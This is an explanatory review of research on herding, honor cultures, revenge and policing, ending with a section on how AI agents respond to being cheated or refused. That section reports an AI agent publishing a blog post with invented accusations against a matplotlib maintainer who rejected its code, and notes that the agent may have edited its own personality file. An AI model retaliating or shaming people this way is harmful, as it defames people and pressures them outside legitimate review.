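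One rival explanation is that some herders migrate with the seasons and fight with farmers when their animals arrive before the harvest. To test this, Cao and colleagues separated migratory herders from settled ones. Settled herding was also associated with more conflict overall, and the association held outside the growing season, when there are few crops for animals to damage.

### Signs of revenge in the conflict data

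To distinguish revenge from other conflict, Cao and colleagues looked at when the fighting happened. After a year without conflict, groups with and without a herding past were equally likely to have conflict. After a year with conflict, groups with a herding past had more conflict afterwards than groups without one. The difference was largest in the first month after an event and close to zero from the fourth month on.

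A feud would produce this pattern. Where people are more willing to retaliate, one mistaken attack leads to many more, as in the earlier example of the cow that fell into a ravine. Two societies could therefore have the same number of first attacks but very different amounts of violence. Cao and colleagues offer the same explanation, in which a misunderstood threat or an attack for short-term gain starts the conflict and retaliation continues it.

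But the data record where an event took place, and the timing test does not identify who was retaliating against whom. If the same rebels raid a district twice in a month, the second raid looks like a reprisal. Anything that makes conflicts last longer in herding areas, such as open range where fighters are hard to catch, would produce the same timing as revenge.

Descriptions of conflicts in Africa provide more direct evidence. Of about 130,000 events, 1,973 were described with words related to revenge or punishment. Cao and colleagues sorted language groups into those without conflict, those with conflict but no mention of revenge, and those with at least one mention. With their main controls, 15 points more herding raises the odds of having a mention of revenge, rather than no conflict, by about 60 percent. It raises the odds of having conflict without a mention, rather than no conflict,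 by about 13 percent, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

The comparison exaggerates the role of revenge, because a group with more events is more likely to have at least one whose description mentions it. If 1.5 percent of descriptions mentioned revenge in every group, a group with ten events would have a 14 percent chance of at least one mention, and a group with a hundred would have a 78 percent chance. Herding groups have more events, so some of the gap would appear even if revenge were no more common in their conflicts than in those of other groups.

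A further test avoids this problem by comparing individual events. Event descriptions that mention herders or herding are more likely to mention revenge, even when Cao and colleagues control for the country, year, source and length of the description. Reporters could still be biasing the result, since they may be quicker to call a killing revenge when it involves cattle.

### What descendants of herders say about revenge

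Cao and colleagues also used a survey of about 74,000 people in 75 countries, who rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to punish and to take revenge. The survey's designers had chosen questions that predicted how people punished others in experiments with real money. Respondents did not state their ethnic group, so the researchers assigned each one the average herding score of the ancestors of people in the same region.

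| Question | Change in answer with 15 points more herding |
|---|---|
| Would punish someone who treats them unfairly, even at a cost | 0.22 points |
| Would punish someone who treats others unfairly, even at a cost | 0.21 points |
| Would take revenge at the first occasion if treated very unjustly | 0.15 points |

All three effects are small, and the effect on revenge, which the theory is about, is the weakest. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and loses even that significance when the calculation allows for similarities among people in the same country. The survey is better evidence that descendants of herders punish unfairness in general. Strong reciprocators would do that too, even when the victim is a stranger and even if they don't care about being known as dangerous to rob.

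Older sources suggest that the attitude is not merely a reaction to recent wars. In folklore from about 1,100 societies, terms related to violence, punishment and revenge appear more often where people depended more on herds. This measure has some of the same weaknesses as Fouka and Schläpfer's folklore measure. In ethnographers' reports on 60 societies, herding peoples approved more than other peoples did of violence against other societies and against members of their own society who lived elsewhere. There was no clear difference in approval of violence within the local community.

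This last result fits Moritz's account of Africa, where the main threat came from outside and the group's reputation mattered more than the individual's. It fits the American South less well. The hypothesis was first proposed to explain why men there kill each other in arguments, and many of those men presumably knew each other.

### Three evolutionary explanations

Even if herding peoples are more vengeful, deterring thieves is only one possible reason for it. Linquist compares what the competing evolutionary explanations predict, and the table gives a simplified version.

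| Explanation | Where men should be quick to retaliate | What should happen when herders become farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft deterrence through culture: norms spread because they help herders keep their animals | Among herders who have the norms | The readiness fades, slowly if many customs support it |
| Runaway transmission: norms spread because people copy them, whether or not they help | Wherever the norms have spread, among herders and farmers alike | The readiness can persist even when it is harmful |
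| Evolved mechanism: everyone has an inborn response to threats to reputation, and circumstances set how easily it is triggered | Wherever losing face means losing resources, whatever parents teach | The readiness changes quickly |

Linquist tested these predictions in a pilot study of about 20 societies, five of them herders. He used an archive of thousands of ethnographic texts in which anthropologists have labeled each paragraph by subject. For each society, he calculated the share of the selected paragraphs that dealt with each subject. The horticulturalists in the table are small-scale growers.

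| Subject | Herders | Horticulturalists | Intensive farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels and insults within the group | 34.5% | 19.2% | 23.0% |
| Assault, slander and similar offenses | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| Gossip, ridicule and other informal control | 3.2% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Theft and other property offenses | 5.7% | 8.0% | 16.2% |

The first row supports the link between herding and touchiness at the 5 percent level, but Linquist compared 18 subjects, and about one would be expected to reach that level by chance. He writes that offenses against persons were most common among herders, but in his figures they are more common among horticulturalists. Informal control is as rare among intensive farmers as among herders, so its rarity is not specific to herding. The shares also depend on what anthropologists chose to write about, and those who expected herders to be fierce may have recorded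 more of their quarrels.

Some societies do not fit this pattern. Two intensive farming societies encouraged or tolerated aggression in children. Among the Saami, who herd reindeer in Scandinavia, parents spanked children to teach them not to fight, yet quarrels were relatively common in the texts about them. Honor norms also flourish in places without herds, such as the Philadelphia streets that Anderson described. Herding is therefore not necessary for an honor culture, and herding peoples do not always raise their children to be aggressive.

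Linquist rejects runaway transmission because it predicts no relationship between touchiness and livelihood. He also thinks a purely inborn mechanism fits the Saami poorly, since it should lead all herders, including them, to encourage aggression in their children. He prefers a version of theft deterrence in which many customs support the same disposition, so it survives if one of them is lost. The Maasai and the Chukchee of Siberia, for example, live far apart, but young men in both societies trained for battle with mock raids. But the argument about the Saami rests on a single ethnographer, and a theory in which any one custom can be missing is hard to refute with evidence from one society.

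How long the disposition lasts is better evidence. The association that Cao and colleagues found is with how people's ancestors lived, and it holds when they control for herding on the same land today. The insulted students in Michigan came from prosperous families and had presumably never guarded a herd. If the disposition responded only to the risk of theft, it should have disappeared by now. If it responds to reputation, it might have lasted, because a man whose neighbors would despise him for backing down has something to lose even if he owns no cattle. Runaway transmission is also more plausible as an explanation of why honor norms last than of why they began.

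Dale Lott and Benjamin Hart suggested in 1977 that a herdsman has to dominate his cattle to control them and may carry this manner over to people. This explanation doesn't depend on theft or reputation, so if it is right, herders would be aggressive even where nobody steals.

### Association, cause and deterrence

The association between herding and conflict is well established, at least for the past few decades. Herding plausibly caused the difference, but this is unproven because nobody assigned peoples to herd or to farm. Some land suits herds better than crops, and researchers could try to use this as a natural experiment. Cao and colleagues decided against it, partly because the available measure of suitable land omits the Americas. That measure also depends on the same ethnographic data as the measure of herding, so the same historical factors could distort both.

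One argument against a hidden cause is that it would need an unlikely combination of effects. It would have to be more common where people herd, start no conflicts by itself, and yet prolong conflicts in which people seek revenge. But poor local policing might do this. It does not give two families a reason to quarrel, but after a first killing it leaves the dead man's brothers to respond themselves. Policing may well be poor on remote grazing land. The folklore and the survey suggest that people in these places also think differently about revenge, which counts against policing as the whole explanation. They do not show how much of the violence comes from inherited norms and how much from the present lack of police help.

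Altheimer's study of 51 nations, as described by Uskul and Cross, found more homicide where resources were scarce and law enforcement was weak. This combination explained homicide rates better than economic inequality or ethnic diversity did. Honor cultures should develop under these conditions, but killers also have less reason to fear arrest, which could explain the result without any honor culture.

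The evidence is weakest for deterrence, the mechanism in the game-theoretic models. Cao and colleagues find that after peaceful years, conflict is as frequent among herding peoples as among others, and they regard this as consistent with deterrence. But if fear of revenge protected herding peoples, they might be expected to suffer fewer first attacks than others. The rates could be equal because herders' animals attract more attackers and their reputation deters just as many, or because neither has any effect. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow individual herders and record whether those known for retaliating lose fewer animals than neighbors with similar herds who don't retaliate.

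## What happens when police and courts arrive

In all the models, retaliation loses its value once someone else reliably punishes offenders. Three studies of North America test this by comparing places within one country, because countries with good and bad police also differ in many other ways. The state reached these places at different times or governed them with different strength. All of them have been under an established state for at least a century, so the studies also show how long the effects of weak law can last.

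### Settlers near and far from the Mounties

The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that western Canada became more peaceful than the American West because the Mounties, the Canadian federal police, arrived before the settlers. The economist Pascual Restrepo tested this idea within Canada in *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace in the Canadian Prairies* (2015). He compared places in Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba by their distance from an early Mounted Police fort when settlers arrived, between about 1890 and 1920. Near the forts, the Mounties enforced contracts and protected the settlers' property.

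There are no homicide statistics for those years, so Restrepo used the 1911 census. Far from the forts, widows outnumbered widowers, which suggests unusually many men had died. He suspects homicide but says nobody knows for certain. Accidents at work also kill more men than women, and widowers may have remarried or moved away more often than widows.

Restrepo reported later, more direct figures in *Canada's History of Violence* (The New York Times, 2015). In 2014, communities that had been at least 62 miles from a fort during the settlement had 45 percent more homicides per person and 55 percent more violent crimes than those closer to one. The gap remains when he allows for population size and urbanization. But the Mounties did not place their forts at random, and they may have favored districts likely to prosper. A place that was remote in 1900 may also still be far from good jobs, a hospital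 or a police station, which could raise its homicide rate without any inherited culture.

To separate people from their surroundings, Restrepo looked at 737 hockey players from the prairies who played in the National Hockey League between 1980 and 2007. Poor policing at home cannot directly explain how a man behaves on the ice in another city. Players born outside the Mounties' early reach averaged about 1.4 penalty minutes per game and the others about 1 minute, a difference of about 100 minutes over a career. The difference holds between players on the same team and in the same position, with similar age, experience, height and weight.

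How teams choose players might explain some of it. Teams have employed some men mainly to fight, and a boy from a remote town may have had a better chance of reaching the league as a fighter than as a scorer. A player's position doesn't show whether he was hired mainly to fight. Penalties also cover fouls such as tripping, which may have nothing to do with honor.

Restrepo also finds that a strong police presence during settlement displaced violent customs that immigrants had brought with them. If so, the Mounties both kept an honor culture from developing and weakened ones that already existed.

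### Minerals found before and after statehood

Gold, like cattle, attracts people willing to take it by force. In *The Wild West Is Wild*, Couttenier, Grosjean and Sangnier (2017) used records of about 17,500 mineral discoveries in the United States and checked whether each site already belonged to a colony or to a county within a state. They treated the western territories as not yet organized because law enforcement there was minimal. Of the 3,108 present-day counties in their data, 849 had mineral discoveries, and 217 of those had at least one before statehood.

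The comparison is valid if luck largely determined whether prospectors or the state came first. Some evidence supports this. Private prospectors searched wherever they hoped to get rich, while the government expanded mainly because of population pressure and rivalry with other powers. Mineral deposits explain less than 1 percent of the variation in when counties became part of a state or colony.

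Counties with more discoveries before statehood had more violent crime in 2000 than other counties in the same state. Discoveries after statehood made no clear difference. The effect of the earlier discoveries is modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in their number is associated with a 0.04-standard-deviation increase in murders and assaults, which is close to the effect of education or income. There is almost no such pattern for property and drug crimes.

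The result is about the same when Couttenier and colleagues count only discoveries within ten years of statehood, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect the longer history of mining where discoveries came early. But other, unmeasured differences could account for the entire effect if they were only 1.13 times as important as all the measured ones. They would have to be more than four times as important to explain away the link between herding and armed conflict. The crime figures also count arrests, so they would be higher where the police are more active.

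Couttenier and colleagues found usable 19th-century homicide records for 63 counties. The five with early discoveries averaged 24 homicides a year per 100,000 people, compared with 10 in counties that had only later discoveries and 7 in counties without any. The researchers also report that a new discovery in one of the five raised the homicide rate by almost 100 percent. That figure is relative to other counties, where the rate appeared to fall after discoveries, though not by a statistically clear amount. Once that fall is included, the rise in the five counties is only about a third of their average rate. Even this may be too high, because the population figures assume steady growth between censuses. A gold rush can bring in thousands of people within months, which makes the homicide rate look higher than it is.

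These records begin only after a county joined a state or colony, so they show that places with a lawless past were violent after the law arrived, but not how violent they had been before.

### The same settlers under strong and weak institutions

Grosjean (2014), in *A History of Violence*, studies Scots-Irish settlers in different parts of America. More than 200,000 of them, mostly Protestants from Ulster, arrived between 1717 and 1775 from a region with a long history of weak government and violence. Historical records suggest that they were at first equally violent in Virginia and New England. Between 1676 and 1800, they made up less than 4 percent of the population there but 18 percent of homicide assailants.

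Grosjean compared the share of Scots and Scots-Irish settlers in each county in 1790 with homicide rates from 2000 to 2007. In the Deep South, a settler share one percentage point higher was associated with 25 percent more homicides by white offenders, or 18 percent more when she compared only counties in the same state. She found no such link in the North.

To test whether institutions explain the difference, she used two rough measures of their strength. One is the age of the county in 1790, because a county got sheriffs, courts and jails when it was formally created. The other is the number of newspapers per person in 1840, because newspapers help hold officials to account. The table shows the estimated difference in homicide today associated with a one-percentage-point larger share of Scots-Irish settlers. The first and last rows are hypothetical counties that combine the extremes of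 both measures.

| County | All homicides | Homicides by white offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Newest, with the fewest newspapers | +54% | +80% |
| Average | +18% | +15% |
| Oldest, with the most newspapers | Below zero | Below zero |

The extra homicides are mainly between acquaintances, as one would expect if men kill over their reputations. Robberies and drunkenness are not consistently higher in these counties. German settlers arrived at about the same time and for similar reasons, but their share of the population in 1790 does not predict homicide in the South.

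Weak institutions were not associated with more homicide where few Scots-Irish had settled. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which anyone without a court learns to retaliate. In Grosjean's data, weak law seems to have preserved an honor culture rather than created one. This might be another case of critical mass. The mining counties suggest that a valuable prize can start such a culture, although their first settlers may have brought violent customs too.

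The evidence is limited because only 39 of the counties with 1790 data are in the Deep South. Newspapers also reflect trade and town life, although Grosjean controls for income, education and population. She advises caution about this part of her results because she could check whether the settlers chose unusually violent places, but not whether something else made institutions weak and people violent.

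### Why the violence lasts

Honor may have survived in these places because it was still useful. Men who had grown powerful through violence could influence the courts once they arrived. Juries that excused revenge, like the southern ones described in 1934, would also have encouraged more revenge. In their 2013 draft, Couttenier and colleagues attribute part of the lasting violence to the poor quality of later courts. People in counties where the courts stayed weak had reason to keep relying on themselves.

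The hockey players are better evidence that habits can outlast their usefulness, since players from both kinds of place face the same referees and opponents. What they learned growing up is a more likely explanation for the difference between them. Where fighting is an advantage, parents who want their children to do well teach them to fight. But many parents teach what helped them when they were young, so the lesson can be a generation out of date. Restrepo writes, however, that players often become less influenced by their background as they gain experience in the league.

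Grosjean found similar signs of upbringing in the Deep South. People there who reported Scots-Irish ancestry were 6 percentage points more likely to keep a gun at home and had less confidence in the federal government and the Supreme Court. On average, these differences were more than four times as large among people born before 1953 as among younger people.

The link between Scots-Irish settlement and homicide in the South weakened by about 3.4 percent a year between 1980 and 2007, a rate that would halve it every 20 years. Some of this decline may come from the sharp fall in the national homicide rate in the 1990s, because a general fall shrinks the gap between counties even if their cultures stay the same. The link also can't have weakened at this rate ever since the settlers arrived, because it would then have been about 700 times as strong in 1790 as in 1980. If honor did fade, most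 of the decline probably came late.

### An example of delayed decline

If nobody wants to be the first to stop retaliating, we would expect a late decline. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Suppose someone does a man 10 in damage. If he retaliates, he gets the damage made good but suffers 8 in danger and injury. If he goes to court, the court makes the damage good with probability q. However, men who retaliate look down on those who don't. Their contempt costs a man who goes to court 6 if everyone else retaliates, and proportionally less if fewer do. If x is the share of men who retaliate, going to court costs him on average

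10(1 − q) + 6x.

He should retaliate if this is more than 8, which is the case when x is above (10q − 2)/6.

| Court's success rate (q) | Cost of court if all others retaliate | Cost of court if nobody else retaliates | Cost of retaliating | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 9 | 8 | Retaliation |
| 50% | 11 | 5 | 8 | Either custom |
| 90% | 7 | 1 | 8 | Going to court |

At 50 percent, the court is good enough to replace retaliation, because a man would lose 5 per dispute instead of 8 if everyone used it. But a man who goes to court while the others still retaliate loses 11, so everyone goes on retaliating.

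Suppose the court starts at 10 percent and improves by 5 percentage points every decade. After 20 years it reaches 20 percent, and from then on everyone would gain if all switched at once. But no man gains by switching alone until the court passes 80 percent, after 140 years. For the 120 years in between, the honor culture survives even though a better arrangement is available.

Like the two valleys with the same herds, two towns can therefore have opposite customs even when both their courts now work half the time, if one court used to be reliable and the other was not. This fits the lasting gap between Canadian communities near the old forts and those far from them. In the simulation with police, by contrast, honor agents became rare when police were more than 50 percent effective, whatever the starting shares.

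The decline can be fast once it begins. At a success rate of 50 percent, the turning point is x = 0.5. If newcomers who always go to court make up 60 percent of the town, x falls to 0.4 and a man who goes to court loses 5 + 2.4 = 7.4. That is less than the 8 he loses by retaliating, so the old residents start to switch as well, and each switch reduces the loss from going to court for everyone else. The new custom is also hard to reverse, because the court's success rate would have to fall below 20 percent before a man gained by being the first to retaliate again.

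The example assumes that everyone knows what his neighbors think. The psychologists Joseph Vandello, Dov Cohen and Sean Ransom argued in 2008 that honor norms in the American South persist partly because men there overestimate how much other men approve of aggression. Suppose the court succeeds half the time and everyone believes that 70 percent of men would look down on someone who used it, when in fact only 30 percent would. A man then expects to lose 5 + 4.2 = 9.2 by going to court, so he retaliates. His actual expected loss from going to court is 5 + 1.8 = 6.8. His neighbors see him retaliate and conclude that he approves of it, which reinforces their mistaken belief.

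Mistakes about what neighbors think are hard to measure, because researchers usually compare what people say about themselves with what others believe about them. Men may claim to be more peaceful than they are, which would make their neighbors' estimates more accurate than they seem. But if the mistake is real, a government could weaken the honor culture without improving the courts, by letting people find out what their neighbors think. This would not work if most men really did despise anyone who went to court.

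### Courts that only publish judgments

The court in the example can make an offender pay. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, model an institution that only announces who is in good standing. It cannot fine or jail anyone, and the public decides how to respond.

In each meeting, one person can give up c to provide another with a larger benefit b. Cooperative people help those in good standing and refuse to help the rest. Under a strict rule, a person is in good standing if he helped someone in good standing or refused to help someone in bad standing, and is in bad standing otherwise.

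This rule fails if everyone judges privately. Suppose Anna refuses to help Ben because she thinks he is a cheat. Carl, who has heard only good things about Ben, thinks badly of Anna and refuses to help her, which makes Carl look bad to Anna's friends. Such disagreements multiply until half the population thinks well of any given person, however he behaves. Cheats then do better than cooperators, and cooperation collapses.

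A public judge prevents this because everyone accepts the same verdict. With b = 3, c = 1 and a judge who is wrong 5 percent of the time, cooperators are in good standing 95 percent of the time and earn 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 per round. A lone cheat is in good standing only when an error helps him, which happens 9.5 percent of the time, so he earns 3 × 0.095, or about 0.29. Cheating therefore doesn't spread, even though the judge never punishes anyone by force.

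Judging takes effort, so somebody has to pay the judge. In this example, people would be willing to pay a tax of up to 1.9 per round, because without the judge they would earn nothing. The institution can deter tax evasion by checking who has paid and announcing that evaders are in bad standing. Cooperative people will keep paying only if the chance of catching an evader is higher than the tax divided by 1.9. If the tax is half of the 1.9, the institution has to catch more than half of evaders in each round. Kessinger and Plotkin also find that regular audits of the judges can keep people from buying a good reputation with bribes.

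The model does not explain how such an institution starts. The institution's verdicts also matter only to people who need partners, so a cattle thief could ignore them. In a feud that began with a false accusation, a public verdict could settle who was in the wrong, but it would not by itself free the injured family from the duty to retaliate for a beating.

In the cattle model, the institution could also make retaliation more worthwhile if it announced who had not retaliated after a theft instead of who had cheated, because a larger share of thieves would then know this about their targets.

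### Police whom people distrust

A judge who can't use force depends entirely on people accepting the verdict, but even police with guns and jails need people to call them. In the example of delayed decline, a man's choice depends on how well he thinks the court works. Suppose it succeeds 90 percent of the time, but people who remember a worse court believe it succeeds 40 percent of the time. If everyone else retaliates, a man who believes this expects to lose 6 + 6 = 12 by going to court, when he would really lose 7. So he retaliates, and neither he nor his neighbors find out that the court has improved.

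Better policing may therefore change little until people see it work in cases like their own. The Mounties had an advantage over most reformed police forces because many settlers arrived after the Mounties did and had no earlier bad experience with them.

Distrust can also be accurate. If the police help one half of a town 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, they are 50 percent effective on average. In the example, the first group would go to court and the second would retaliate, if each man cared only about his own group's opinion. An observer who knew only the average might blame the second group's culture, although its members are responding sensibly to how rarely the police help them.

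Distance from a fort is also an imperfect measure of how much people could rely on the Mounties. The Canadian government sent them to prepare the Indigenous peoples of the prairies for the arrival of white settlers, as well as to protect those settlers. An Indigenous family beside a fort may have had less reason to call on the Mounties than a settler family a day's ride away.

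## How AI agents respond to being cheated, attacked or refused

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages, trading or running code, with little human direction. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of human text and responds to written instructions, called a prompt. Researchers can have these agents play the same games they use to study people, thousands of times and cheaply.

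Three responses to a cheat look alike in these games. The first is conditional play, in which an agent cooperates with a partner who cooperates and stops when the partner stops. This protects the agent from further losses and requires no wish to hurt anyone. The second is to give something up to harm a cheat whom the agent will never meet again, when nobody else will find out. The third, retaliation meant to be seen, is the only one that resembles honor. It also requires the agent to give something up, but it can deter others who hear about it, as the herder's revenge did.

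| Response | Immediate effect on the agent's own payoff | What it should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional play | A gain, or at least no loss | What the same partner will probably do next |
| Costly punishment without a future | A loss | How unfair the cheat was |
| Retaliation meant to be seen | A loss | Whether future opponents will hear of it |

### Returning a defection

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. In each round, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The models played each other and simple programs such as Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Each round had a 10, 25 or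 75 percent chance of being the match's last, depending on the tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave the models this probability in the prompt and instructed them to maximize their total score.

The table shows how often three of the models defected immediately after being exploited (cooperating while their partner defected).

| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
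| 10% chance of ending | 84.5% | 96.6% | did not play |
| 25% chance of ending | 81.5% | 98.3% | did not play |
| 75% chance of ending | 83.3% | 100% | did not play |
| 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 76.6% | 89.0% | did not play |
| 10%, three language models and two programs | 52.7% | 90.9% | 37.4% |

After a round of mutual cooperation, the models almost always cooperated again, so most of these defections were responses to being exploited. Gemini's 100 percent is the exception, because in that tournament it defected whatever its partner did. GPT-4o mini's 83.3 percent is based on only six cases.

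Even the high rates are evidence only of conditional play. A player who retaliates by defecting gets 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects again, and 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, so retaliating requires no sacrifice in that round. New opponents also knew nothing about a model's earlier matches, so the model could not gain a reputation for retaliating.

One program in the tournaments defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. A model that cooperated in the first round can forgive the defection and earn 3 in every later round, or it can copy the defection, after which the two take turns exploiting each other and the model earns 5 and 0 alternately. If the chance of the match ending after each round is 10 percent, forgiving earns an average of 30 from then on and copying about 26. If the chance is 75 percent, forgiving earns 4 and copying about 5.3.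 Retaliating against this program therefore earns more only when the match will probably end soon. A reputation for retaliation, by contrast, is most valuable to someone with a long future, so a model concerned with honor should retaliate less as matches get shorter. Gemini retaliated slightly more often when the chance of ending rose from 10 to 25 percent.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the models' styles as distinctive and persistent "fingerprints", and Gemini did retaliate more than GPT-4o mini in every tournament. But GPT-4o mini's retaliation rate fell from 84.5 to 52.7 percent when it faced different opponents, even though the chance of the game ending was the same. A model's rate in one tournament is therefore weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere, and even weaker evidence of what the much stronger models that have replaced all three would do.

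### Paying to punish a cheat

A better test of revenge requires the model to give up points to take it. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave a model and its partner 100 points each. Each could give the other 50, which would be doubled. The model had given its 50 and then learned that the partner had given nothing, which left the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model could now give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. The prompt described no further rounds and no audience, so a model that only maximized its own points would do nothing.

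Li and Shirado found that models that reason step by step were less willing to cooperate, and less willing to punish, than models that do not. *Outraged AI* (2025) seems to conflict with this, since according to its full title, language models put emotion before cost when they enforce fairness. In one of its studies, the models made 60 decisions about punishing unfair divisions of money under each of two prompts. One prompt told them to report their emotional reactions, and the other did not mention emotion. The comparison is needed because asking about outrage may produce it. "Emotion" here means what the models wrote about themselves.

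These results do not necessarily conflict, because the tasks and models differed. They suggest that neither cold calculation nor quick anger is a fixed property of language models.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for retaliation in a ten-round game. In each round, four agents received 20 tokens each and could put any number into a shared pot. Each token contributed returned 0.4 to every agent, so the contributor lost 0.6 for each token while the group as a whole gained. In one version, agents could then pay 1 token to anonymously take 3 from another member. Teo ran this with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a freely available model family, using 24 groups for each combination of settings.

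When people play this game, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. Among the Qwen agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. Three of the six model sizes mostly punished the members who had contributed more, while the largest mostly punished those who had contributed less. Teo also tried calling the punishment a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", and concluded that the word did not explain whom the agents targeted.

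People sometimes punish generous members because they suspect those members of having punished them. Teo found no sign of this in AI agents. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every size. But agents had little chance to retaliate in this game. They did not know who had punished them, and the prompt that Teo prints for the punishment stage lists only the current contributions, so an agent that saw nothing else would not have known it had been punished.

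In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) also let agents in a public goods game pay to punish or reward one another. They found that reasoning models tended to free ride on what others contributed. Free riders have the same reason to leave punishment to others, just as doves leave it to retaliators.

### Punishing in front of others

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) comes closest to testing honor. It used language-model agents to repeat a human study of third-party punishment, in which someone pays to punish a person who treated somebody else unfairly. In the human study, other participants later trusted such punishers with more money. The agents did too, but the effect was a little over half as large. Agents punished 16 percentage points less often when others would not learn about it, which the researchers attribute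 to concern for reputation.

The gap shows that an audience can affect punishment, which none of the other experiments tested. But the punisher was not the victim, and the audience was deciding whom to trust with money, so punishing earned the punisher a reputation for cooperation. A herder instead needs to show thieves that he is dangerous to rob.

Models may also punish more in public because they have learned a pattern from human writing, in which people often behave better when others are watching. This explanation is simpler than concern for reputation, and it could hold even if a model's reputation had no effect on what it earned.

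*SODE* (2026) makes a similar comparison by varying how much agents are observed and whether the strangers they meet have good, middling or bad public scores. It measures how often the agents cooperate, so it offers evidence about whether they want to look fair, but not about whether they want to look dangerous.

Some agents hardly react to being cheated. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) had language models act as buyers and as experts who, like car mechanics, know more than buyers about what the buyers need. The experts could do too little work, do too much or overcharge. Over 16 rounds, repeated dealings did little to keep the experts honest, because the buyers rarely punished or avoided those who cheated. Without reputations, experts with no assigned preferences intended to do too little work about 6 percentage points more often, but experts assigned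 to be self-interested showed no clear difference.

### A society without a ruler

Simulated societies give agents more ways to respond. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, in which agents needed food and land to survive. Each day, every agent chose whether to farm, trade or fight others for what they had. The design follows the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the 17th century that people without a ruler live in a state of war until they agree to obey one. The agents fought at first, then submitted to a single ruler and lived in peace.

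This outcome is weak evidence about honor. Agents fought to gain resources, so the number of fights does not distinguish robbery from revenge. Hobbes's argument also appears in many books and essays, and a language model in a setting built around it may reproduce what it has read. To find honor, researchers would have to check whether agents who fought back were attacked less afterwards, and whether others began to copy them.

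### The attack on a software maintainer

The best-known case outside the laboratory began on 10 February 2026, when an AI agent with the GitHub account crabby-rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. According to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*, tests suggested that the change made the code about 36 percent faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it because the project required human involvement in new code and he had written up the task as practice for beginners.

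The agent replied in public that reviewers should judge the code and not the coder. It also linked to its own blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented facts. The agent later published an apology.

Much of this is on the public record, but the record doesn't show who decided on the attack. In a series of posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used GitHub records to show that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that a person was doing all the work by hand, but a person could still have sent the agent one short instruction.

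The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said that the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and denied having ordered the attack or read it beforehand. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the attack drew criticism, the operator told it to "act more professional", but left it running for days.

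The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, to push back when necessary and not to be an asshole. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* points out that the file uses none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have written that line itself.

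This is hard to verify because no outsider has seen the operator's messages to the agent. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent.

The attack resembled retaliation in an honor culture because it was public and aimed at the person who had refused the agent. But the operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work, so it would probably have written about the refusal in public anyway. Writing the post also took the agent almost no effort. Shambaugh understood the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which would make it pressure over one decision. Retaliation in an honor culture is also meant to deter other people, and nothing indicates that the agent was trying to influence other maintainers.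 Shambaugh found no further attacks, and the agent went on submitting code to other projects.

Even if the agent acted alone, one case can't show that AI agents are disposed to retaliate. If 1,000 agents each received 100 refusals, and one refusal in 100,000 provoked an attack, we should expect one attack. That attack would make the news, while the other 99,999 refusals would go unnoticed. Estimating the rate of retaliation would require counting refusals as well as attacks. The case also can't be attributed to a particular model, because the operator switched between several models from different companies.

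The case shows that an agent with an ordinary personality file and little supervision can do real harm to someone's reputation. Shambaugh estimated in an earlier post that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent.

### Role-play, wording and imitation

A prompt can make an AI agent vengeful. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026) simulated types of childhood aggression by giving agents different personalities. The reactively aggressive agent showed a lot of anger and retaliation, but as much empathy and helpfulness as the non-aggressive agent. This resembles the mixture of courtesy and vengeance in honor cultures, except that the researchers wrote the aggression into the agent's personality description.

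Shambaugh later explained the attack on him in a similar way. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*, he says the agent's behavior was not far out of line with its file, which gave it a very human role to play. The internet has plenty of examples of opinionated programmers who stand up for themselves after a rejection.

This explanation fits the case well but does not cover everything. The prompts in the tournaments described no personality, and the models still answered most defections by defecting. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models could not simply have remembered the right moves, because the chance of the game ending varied and some opponents were other language models. That is a good argument against the idea that the models copied a particular strategy from a book, but a weaker one against the idea that they learned from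 many texts that people stop trusting those who cheat them.

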